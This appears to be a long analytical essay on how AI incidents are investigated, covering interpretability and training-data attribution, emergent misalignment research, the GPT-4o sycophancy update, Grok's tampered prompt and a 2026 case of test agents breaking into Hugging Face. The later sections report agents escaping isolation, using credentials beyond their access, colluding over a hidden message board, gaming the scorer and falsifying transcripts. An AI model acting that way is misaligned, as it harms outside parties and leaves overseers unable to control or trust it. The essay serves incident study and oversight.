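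In the pharmacy case, one possible explanation is that the leaflet's title activated the hospital-care feature, which then raised the dose. Another is that the title raised the dose directly. Both are consistent with the model's wrong answer, but they predict different results if engineers suppress the hospital-care feature and leave the title alone. Running that test in the original model can help decide between them. It won't settle every dispute, because two explanations may predict the same results for every experiment run so far. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives. An expert witness could at least repeat the analysis on a random network and on randomly chosen components of the real one. If the results are equally impressive, the original finding is weak evidence for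 the explanation.

A court may not need a complete account. Engineers can test whether changing one component removes the wrong dose from this conversation, just as they can test a disputed entry in a loan file.

### Who can run these experiments

Marks and colleagues gave Team 4 the access that an outside auditor would typically have, and the team failed. It had neither the parameters nor the training data, so the result doesn't show how much the parameters alone would have helped. *AuditBench* (2026) mentions a later contest in which people who could only send prompts failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that looking inside such models was useful but that the methods were fragile and missed some cases. Failing to find an internal cause is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

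Anyone can examine a model whose parameters are public. For other models, investigators need the developer's cooperation or a court order. Cost is another barrier. Ameisen and colleagues say that training a replacement model can take considerable money and effort before investigators can produce the first graph. Using the model's own neurons costs less because they need no extra training. This saving could help an outside investigator more than a large developer.

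A developer that runs the experiments alone can choose those that favor it, just as a bank can choose which explanations to give. An investigator should therefore be able to specify the inputs, the components and the measure of success, or at least repeat the experiments.

### From an internal cause to a person at fault

A successful intervention shows that a part of the model was a cause of the output, for that input and compared with a stated alternative. This alone does not establish who is at fault.

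Suppose patching shows that the hospital-care feature produced the wrong dose. The developer may have trained the model on conversations in which nobody asked where the patient was. The pharmacy may have written a system prompt describing its customers as hospital staff, in which case the feature worked as it should. Or the company that supplied the leaflets may have labelled a hospital leaflet as one for home use. Patching could give the same result in all three cases, so the investigator also needs the system prompt, the leaflet and the records of who approved them.

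Internal evidence can still help an investigator decide where to look. If replacing the activations that come from the leaflet removes the wrong dose, the investigator should first check the leaflet and the software that fetched it. If the wrong dose remains, the model may have learned it during training, and the developer has more to explain.

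## Tracing behaviour back to training and updates

If the wrong dose doesn't come from the leaflet, investigators have to look at earlier decisions. The developer may have trained the model on bad data or with a faulty reward, the score that training software gives each answer to make high-scoring answers more likely. Or someone may have edited the configuration, such as the system prompt, without retraining the model.

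### Retraining without the suspected cause

The cleanest way to test whether certain data caused a behaviour is to train the model again without those data, keep everything else the same, and see whether the behaviour disappears. This applies the but-for test to training. A developer that suspects a batch of outdated leaflets would remove them, repeat the training and ask the new model the customer's question.

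Hardly anyone can afford this kind of retraining for a large model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) call it computationally prohibitive in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. Even a company that could pay for one retraining might not learn much from it, because training is partly random. The software shuffles the examples and may start from random parameters, so two models trained on identical data give somewhat different answers.

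Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured how much chance affects training results. They trained small models on hundreds of random halves of a dataset, repeating the training 20 or 40 times for each half, and divided the variance between repeats on the same half by the variance between different halves.

| Model and task | Models trained | Variance from chance ÷ variance from data |
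|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, classifying images | 12,000 | 3.43 |
| BERT, judging whether a sentence answers a question | 8,000 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2 small, predicting text | 8,000 | 0.39 |

For a typical image, then, chance affected the classifier's output more than the choice of data did. Averaging several runs divides the variance from chance by the number of runs, so it would take four runs to bring it below the variance from data. The two language models varied less, probably because every run started from the same pre-trained parameters. But these figures are for removing half the data. An investigator usually suspects a much smaller part, whose effect would be smaller and harder to distinguish from chance.

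Removing possible causes one at a time can also miss a real one. In an example from *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026), an outcome requires at least one of training data groups A and B, and at least one of groups C and D. Removing any single group changes nothing, so a developer who tested them one at a time would wrongly rule out all four. As with the loan refused on two grounds, the developer would have to remove both groups in a pair to see the effect.

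### Influence functions

Since retraining costs so much, researchers try to predict its results. Their estimates of which training examples contributed to a given output are known as training data attribution. One approach, influence functions, estimates what would happen if training gave a document slightly more weight. For a training document d and an output q, the score is:

influence(d, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(d)

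L is the loss, which is high when the model predicts a text badly. The other parts are:

- ∇L(d), the gradient of the training example, is a list of how much the loss on the document changes as each parameter changes. Training on the document moves the parameters in the opposite direction, so that the model predicts it better.
- H, the Hessian, is a table of how sharply the loss on all the training data curves as the parameters move. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the movement of parameters that the rest of the data hold firmly in place and enlarges the movement of the others.
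- ∇L(q), the gradient of the test loss, is a list of how much the loss on the output under investigation changes with each parameter.

A positive score means that more weight on the document would make the output more likely. Suppose a model has only two parameters, the document's gradient is (2, 1) and the output's is (1, 1). If the curvature is 4 for the first parameter and 0.5 for the second, dividing the document's gradient by these values gives (0.5, 2). The score is 0.5 × 1 + 2 × 1, or 2.5. Most of it comes from the second parameter, although the document's gradient is larger for the first.

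For a model with 52 billion parameters, the Hessian would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to compute. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied influence functions to models of that size using an approximation called EK-FAC. They found that the link between influential documents and the model's output became more abstract as models grew. A document's influence also dropped to almost zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order to the prompt and response. A leaflet that gives the dose before the drug's name may therefore contribute little to an answer about that drug's dose, even though a keyword search would find it.

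A year later, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions mostly don't work on these models. They blamed errors in approximating the Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had reached a stable result. Their more fundamental objection is that a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour.

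### How well the estimates match real retraining

To score an attribution method, researchers usually train models on many random subsets of the training data and check how well the method predicted the ranking of their outputs. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relationship. In Vary and colleagues' tests, EK-FAC scored 0.464 on GPT-2 small when they averaged it over ten models. That is enough to decide which documents to examine first, but much too weak to prove that one of them caused an output. GPT-2 small is also tiny by current standards, with 124 million parameters.

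Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025) directly calculates how a small change in the weight of each training example would carry through every step of training to the final output. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes MAGIC's predictions of the effect of removing training data as near-perfect. MAGIC also applies to one specific model rather than to the average of many models trained the same way, which suits an inquiry into a single event. For each output, however, it must go forwards and backwards through the whole training process. Even to explain one harmful answer, an investigator would need the developer's complete record of the training run and about as much computing power as the training took.

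Researchers can also remove the documents that a method ranks highest, retrain the model, and count how many facts it then gets wrong. Yu and colleagues used this test to check whether methods work better with the gradient of the log-odds than with the gradient of the standard loss. If the model gives the right word a probability of p, the standard gradient is (1 − p) times the log-odds gradient. At a probability of 99%, it is a hundredth as large, so a sentence the model has learned thoroughly gets almost no credit. Switching to log-odds improved every method they tested.

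| Method | Fall in accuracy, standard version | Fall in accuracy, corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 30% | 46% |
| TRAK | 8% | 40% |
| Grad-Dot, which leaves out the Hessian | 7% | 23% |

A larger fall means the method found documents the model depended on. The corrected versions of EK-FAC and Grad-Dot also counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document.

Tracing is harder when many documents state the same fact. Yu and colleagues trained models on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. When 50 documents stated a fact instead of one, the share of those documents that standard TRAK found fell from about 90% to below 10%. Irrelevant documents worded like the question reduced that share to almost zero. The corrections largely solved this for some methods on one of the two tasks, but the other task remained difficult. The dose of a common painkiller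 appears on many web pages in similar words, so an investigator would face both problems.

### When a matching text proves little

An ordinary keyword search did well on those invented facts because the question and the right documents shared unusual names. In a real incident, searching the training data for the harmful sentence can find similar wording without finding what caused the output. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) points out that attribution is supposed to find causal influence. It tested for this by removing the 20, 50 or 100 highest-ranked samples and retraining from scratch.

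Suppose the pharmacy's developer finds a forum post with the wrong dose in the model's training data. The model may have learned the dose from that post, but it may also have learned it from many other pages, or confused two drugs. The most influential examples could even be conversations that don't mention a dose but taught the model to answer medical questions without asking where the patient is.

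### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the best-studied case of bad behaviour that doesn't resemble the data behind it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had security flaws. The model then answered questions unrelated to code in harmful ways, such as by praising Nazis and offering dangerous medical advice. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that about 20% of the model's answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had picked afterwards for their interesting results. The fairer estimate is 6%, the rate on 48 questions chosen in advance.

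*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets that helped isolate the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither produced broad misalignment in the original tests, so training on code in general was not the cause, and insecure code alone was not enough. It apparently mattered that the model gave flawed code to people who hadn't asked for it.

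In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the comparison on four model families. They asked each model eight questions 30 times and had GPT-4o score the answers from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
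| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The row for Qwen3-235B shows why a control is necessary. The model's score fell by 32.1 points after training on insecure code, but it also fell by 11.0 points after training on secure code. A reader who compared only the first and last columns would attribute the whole drop to the security flaws, when part of it came from fine-tuning itself.

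The effect does not appear in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models twice each, with a different random seed each time. Two models showed it both times and three only once, so a laboratory that ran the experiment a single time could have either found or missed the effect in those three. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping earlier would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill, so the decision to continue training was also a but-for cause.

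A control model can be misaligned in ways that the usual questions miss. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational dataset with seven seeds and found almost no misalignment on those questions. When they worded the questions like the training requests, 7.1% of answers were misaligned, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o barely showed this effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore treats the educational control as a matter of degree.

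Mixing in good data can also hide the problem. GPT-4o fine-tuned on data that was only 20% insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when a system prompt required replies in a coding format. An investigator who tests a suspect dataset should therefore use prompts like the one in the incident.

### From the training data to the features

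In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for what connects the narrow training to the broad behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on datasets of 6,000 examples of bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They trained three models on each dataset and tested them with 44 prompts. Training on bad advice made the models misaligned, unlike training on good advice.

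OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning, and found ten features that strongly affect misalignment. The most powerful, called the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering it upwards made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering it downwards suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This is good evidence that the training data caused misaligned answers partly through this feature. OpenAI later reported in *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* that fine-tuning also makes other features less active, and that reactivating some of them can realign the model.

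The toxic persona feature could also serve as a warning. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the feature became noticeably more active when only 5% was bad. A developer who saw such a rise before release would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen trouble.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to trace such features further back, to the web pages that might have created them. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, which made between 17% and 35% of the models' answers misaligned. Fine-tuning on good advice about the same subjects never made more than 0.42% of answers misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for the ones that most activated the features behind the behaviour, and found texts about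 villains, stories of domination and texts about getting around rules.

Fine-tuning on the retrieved documents didn't reliably reproduce the behaviour, although they looked like a convincing origin. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.58%, and that model also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. Training on questions and answers that another model invented from the documents made up to 10.83% of answers misaligned, with few incoherent ones. For Gemma 3 27B, the misalignment rate was 10.42% when the invented questions and answers were based on the retrieved documents and 3.96% when they were based on random ones. The documents' content therefore seems to contribute to the behaviour, but only in a suitable form, such as questions and answers.

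Vetter and colleagues call their attribution correlational. They had no access to the models' real training data and searched a similar public collection instead. They also lacked the resources for the direct test, adding or removing such documents during the original training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Companies have to answer the same question quickly when a product behaves badly after release. OpenAI released its sycophantic version of GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company saw the problem by Sunday 27 April, changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

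OpenAI first attributed GPT-4o's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback, in an explanation quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Its fuller account of 2 May describes an update that combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

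If that is right, the case resembles the bank that refuses only applicants with both a low score and a missed payment. Each change may have been necessary for the result, yet testing them separately would not have revealed the problem. To check, OpenAI would have to train models with different combinations of the changes. Three changes can be combined in eight ways, so training each combination five times would require 40 models. OpenAI describes no such experiment and calls its account an "early assessment". The earlier version behaved better, which is strong evidence that the update caused the sycophancy, but there is only weak evidence about which parts of the update caused it.

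OpenAI is more definite about its own decisions. It had no specific test for sycophancy before release. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because the users who had tried it liked it. These decisions may matter more than the exact effect of each reward to a court deciding whether OpenAI took reasonable care.

### The Grok prompt change of May 2025

On Wednesday 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (404 Media, 2025) reports that one of these questions came from a baseball podcast asking for a player's statistics. By Thursday night, xAI had published a statement saying that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific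 time on Wednesday. xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI said whoever changed Grok's prompt had got around its review process. The company reversed the change and promised more checks. It didn't name the person, and Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* calls their identity a real mystery. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok’s prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an incident that February on an unauthorised prompt change. The second incident is harder to excuse because the company already knew that its controls could fail.

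| | GPT-4o | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Several parts of training, released as one update | The system prompt |
| First public explanation | Five days after the release began | The day after the change |
| What the company identified | The update, and a probable combination of causes within it | The change and its approximate time |
| What remained open | Which changes were necessary | Who made the change |

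A configuration change is easier to trace than a training change because a system prompt is ordinary text. If the company keeps old versions, engineers can see which words changed and when, then replay the question with each version, probably within an hour. A training change alters huge numbers of parameters that nobody can read like a prompt. It often arrives with other changes, and testing it requires a new training run.

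This advantage depends on records that companies usually keep private. Outsiders had to rely on xAI's account of what happened on 14 May. The company then began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change (statement quoted by IT-Online). Outsiders can check the published text, but they can't confirm that Grok is running on it.

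Companies can sometimes trace a fault in training quite precisely if it leaves a distinctive pattern. OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, which the company investigated in *Where the goblins came from*. A "Nerdy" personality setting produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The cause was a reward that accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures, and further training had spread the habit to other settings. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, telling the model not to talk about goblins.

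## How the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident was investigated

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. To find out why, investigators had to combine logs from two companies, the agents' written reasoning and a review of how OpenAI had trained the agents.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it ran the test without its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do. Some agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face used an internal research model trained to persist at long tasks. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained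 credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI says it did not intend any of this.

### Finding out whose agents they were

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. It could tell that an AI agent was responsible, but not which model the agent used or who was running it, according to the forensic software company ElcomSoft. Its records showed much more about what had happened, and Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, as TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reports.

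Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was cautiously mapping out what it could do, according to Fortune (2026). That is a reasonable reading of the actions, but a careful, malicious intruder might leave a similar trail. What appeared to be one agent also turned out to be hundreds. The victim's logs can show which systems were accessed without showing how many agents were involved or what they were trying to do.

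OpenAI had the missing evidence but didn't realise it. On 17 July, it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems, where agents had also been breaking in. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this discovery his favourite detail. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that OpenAI's agents had used.

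These matches are strong evidence because the two companies collected their records separately. But OpenAI did not make the connection until nine days after its agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, and four days after Hugging Face went public. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI's alert was set off by activity that played no part in the break-in, so without that unrelated activity, making the connection might have taken even longer.

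### The warnings that OpenAI missed

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since May. The agents downloaded software through a shared internal service, and some had begun using it to leave each other messages.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff or monitoring found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to | Agents were still exchanging messages this way in late June |
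| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the shared service, which had failed under heavy use the day before | OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the flaw and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI stopped the test and connected it to Hugging Face the next day |

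Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

On 5 July, OpenAI removed the agents' access and switched to a fresh copy of the service, which erased the old messages. By 8 July, agents had built a new message board and found another way onto the internet. The staff had fixed the flaw but had not addressed why the agents were looking for one. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not see the message board's significance at the time. A framework like that of Ezell and colleagues might have helped by prompting them to examine the task and the agents' decisions as well as the software.

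OpenAI later discovered that agents in training had used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials in May. It has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July break-in. Whether anyone at OpenAI knew about the May activity before July would matter a great deal in a dispute over whether the break-in was foreseeable.

### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an outside inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the data.

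The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models were involved, and had OpenAI put them to use or only tested them?
2. What instructions did the agents get?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute?

OpenAI asked to add the last question. It was a fair question, though it directs attention to the test rather than to OpenAI's supervision of it. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

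The investigators' evidence improved between visits. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of intrusion. They could use this sample to reconstruct the break-in, but not to judge how typical its agents were. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, found with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. In the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, all including the original reasoning text, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

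The investigators tested whether they had most of the evidence by choosing 100 messages at random and looking for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although many transcripts had small gaps. A check like this is simple and much more convincing than a company's assurance that it has handed over everything.

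Of the tens of thousands of agents in the test, about 1,200 used the board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part in it. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. But since so many agents were trying similar things, removing any one might not have prevented the break-in. As with the loan refused on two grounds, applying a but-for test to each agent separately could lead to the wrong conclusion that none of them caused the harm.

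The agents' reasoning suggests that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Within hours they had found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But after reading a paper about ExploitGym, they assumed that the scoring software would also check their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained improperly. The investigators understand that OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had. This mistaken assumption was therefore probably one of the causes of the break-in, and the investigators could not have discovered it from Hugging Face's logs.

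### Falsified records and unreliable readers

The same assumption led agents to tamper with the evidence. Agents falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, so that the record showed a different action from the one the agent had taken. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test, but they could not rule out more careful falsification, which would be harder to spot.

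In their reasoning, the agents aimed to fool the automated scorer, never people. They also showed little sign of trying to alter the reasoning itself, which often described the tampering openly. A chain of thought may not be faithful, but here it helped expose errors in the action log. Investigators can't count on this in future incidents, so it would be safer for developers to keep the authoritative log on a system that agents cannot change, and for investigators to compare it with records from elsewhere, such as Hugging Face's.

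Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had AI agents read them and pick out passages for people to check. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, often missed what mattered most, and made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which could make its conduct look better than it was. The investigators noticed no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but doubted that they would have detected one.

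Even the human investigators had trouble following the material. Until their third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a stage of a project, when it was part of an agent's name. Their software for sorting messages could not reliably distinguish attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to alter logs, so they merged the two categories.

Wijk and colleagues think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the AI readers' errors, but they could not have done a similar investigation in six days without AI. Their findings about numbers and the order of events deserve more confidence than those about motives, because it is easier to check a count or trace a message than to judge a summary of reasoning. Future investigators could measure the AI readers' error rate by planting known faults in some transcripts and counting how many the readers find. They could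 also use a model from a company with no stake in the result.

### Which causes the evidence supports

**Weak isolation** is the best-supported explanation. The agents needed internet access to reach Hugging Face, and they got it through the shared service. Both reports describe this route, and the records show each step. Better isolation would have prevented this break-in, whatever the agents were trying to do.

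The evidence about OpenAI's **slow response** is also good, at least for the period before the break-in. If OpenAI had kept the test switched off after 5 July, these agents would not have been running. After restarting the test, OpenAI had about three days to respond between the agents' first access to the internet and their first code on Hugging Face's servers. The delay from 13 to 20 July left agents free to continue attacking OpenAI's own systems, but it can't have caused the break-in, which was over by then.

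The case for **impossible tasks** is strong but less direct. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 were never solved by any model in OpenAI's tests. These make up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. If nothing else distinguished these tasks, the excess-risk formula would put the probability of necessity at about 98% for each unsolved task that appeared on the board. But agents may also spend longer on hard tasks, which gives them more chances to find the board. An investigator could separate the two effects by giving agents solvable and impossible tasks with the same limit on reasoning.

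That overlap also makes it difficult to isolate the effect of using a highly persistent model. OpenAI found that agents with a larger allowance for reasoning were more likely to join the message board. About 95% of the agents in the attack used the persistent internal model, but we can't tell whether it was overrepresented without knowing what share of all the agents under test used it. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part, so agents didn't need the internal model's special training to join in, though the break-in may not have got as far without it.

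Habits learned in training are a plausible explanation for the incident, but the evidence for this explanation is the weakest. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning and actions from past training runs and found that agents had increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to use. One agent obtained the hidden program it was meant to recreate, copied it and received a reward. Agents had also learned to communicate through improvised channels. The overall rate of this communication stayed roughly constant during one training run, but the more serious kind rose sharply.

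The habit's rise during training shows that it came before the incident, but doesn't show that the incident depended on it. Testing whether it did would require retraining the model without the rewarded cheating. The outside investigators couldn't check OpenAI's account of training, because training was outside the scope of their investigation.

After the incident, OpenAI gave models the same kind of test, but with the standing instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its products. In preliminary results, the models' tendency to break into systems outside the test fell by more than 99%. This suggests that leaving out those protections contributed to the break-in. OpenAI changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show which one mattered. The company had also left out safeguards deliberately, which made it more important to keep the agents contained.

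OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents. The combination may well have been necessary, but the claim that it was rare is harder to accept, because agents had been using message boards since May, and Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their own models hacked real systems during testing.

### How the two reports differ

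Both reports came out in late August. OpenAI's report drew on the outside investigators' work, but the investigators did not see the report before publication or check its claims. The two reports agree on the main events and differ mostly in what they cover. OpenAI describes the damage, the training and its response, while Wijk and colleagues concentrate on what the agents did together and why.

OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to the test, whereas Wijk and colleagues think that learning about the scorer mattered more. Both aims appear in the transcripts, so the two accounts differ in emphasis. The difference still affects the remedy, because hiding the solutions better would not stop agents that were trying to learn about the scorer.

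OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to alter records of the agents' actions affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in the transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Both could be true if the transcripts came from different logs than the ones the graders and monitors see, but someone with access to both would have to check.

The number of impossible tasks in ExploitGym is uncertain. Wijk and colleagues cite its creators' estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, yet models had solved all but 22% of the tasks. Some models may have got the right answer in another way, or the estimate may be too high.

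Zvi Mowshowitz was disappointed by the lack of self-reflection in OpenAI's report, especially about its decisions and safety culture. He was far more impressed by the outside report, as he writes in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. His criticism of OpenAI seems fair. To decide who was at fault, an investigator would want to know why on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June and who approved its return on 7 July. The outside investigators had no mandate to judge those decisions, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

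### What a full inquiry would need

According to The Decoder, METR had argued in July that independent researchers should lead investigations into the most serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. METR wants them to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's remedies would address its causes. Such an investigation requires much more access than the investigators had at OpenAI.

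| What METR wants | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind most of the activity |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small parts missing |
| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
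| Automated searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| For the most thorough inquiries, retraining without suspected data | Outside the agreed scope |

The investigators did not have the main model, which was probably the most serious limitation. With it, they could have changed the tasks, the instructions or the reasoning allowance one at a time, instead of inferring causes from transcripts. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower inquiry to publish basic facts sooner.

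Two critics, Arnold and Llerena, point out in a passage quoted by Common Dreams that OpenAI consented to the only known examinations of the incident. They want a federal body that can compel companies to provide documents and testimony, as the NTSB can after a plane crash.

In Tempe, the NTSB could trace the causes up to Uber's management and the state of Arizona, whereas the inquiry at OpenAI stopped well before that point. But the NTSB still relied on Uber's data, so investigators with legal powers still need the company's help. AI investigators have a potential advantage over aircraft investigators, who cannot repeat a crash, because they can rerun a model many times if the company gives them access to it.

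TechSpot reports that OpenAI faces a Senate investigation. METR's president testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

### Why companies limit access

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside investigators' report, except the inquiry's general scope and terms. According to Wijk and colleagues, the investigators' private report included more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning, and OpenAI let them publish 30. They paraphrased some of the others. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

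Some of the other limits had practical reasons. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the internal model either, and it had moved the model into restricted storage after the incident. That is a sensible precaution with a model that has just broken into another company, and it doesn't rule out supervised experiments later in an environment with no outside connection. OpenAI also said it could not reconstruct exactly when each action happened with the time and computing power available, so the investigators had to estimate the times.

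Voluntary access also puts pressure on the investigators. Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced judgment calls during drafting and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions. The pressure would be much weaker if companies had to let investigators in.

Cotra (2026), one of the three investigators, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers can judge the conclusions for themselves and spot investigators who are too friendly to a company. She accepts that the three investigators' own report fell short of this, because they described their methods but did not share the prompts they had given their AI readers.

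METR later worked at Anthropic under quite different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Given Anthropic's announcement about independent evaluators, they expect the terms to differ in future.

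In a larger assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, by contrast, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a more serious reason than commercial advantage alone, since helping competitors speed up could itself increase risk. But it means outsiders have to take METR's judgment largely on trust. METR did secure the right to say that Anthropic had removed evidence, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

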